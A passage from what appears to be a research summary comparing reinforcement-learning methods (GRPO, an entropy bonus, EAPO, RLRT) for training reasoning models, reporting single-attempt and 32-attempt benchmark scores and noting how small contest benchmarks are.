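| EAPO | 31.0% | 61.3% | 34.0% | 65.6% |

On the larger model, GRPO improved the single-attempt score but solved fewer problems within 32 attempts than the untrained model. The entropy bonus recovered little of that loss, while EAPO improved both scores. RLRT, another method in the comparison, came within a point of EAPO on single attempts with the 8B model and reached 62.7% within 32 attempts. Four of the six benchmarks are contests with only about 30 problems each, so solving one more problem can raise a contest score by more than three points.

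EAPO's advantage over GRPO was smaller for a version of Qwen3-4B that already had extensive training in reasoning. EAPO scored 72.4% with one attempt and 88.9% with 32, while GRPO scored 70.4% and 86.6%.
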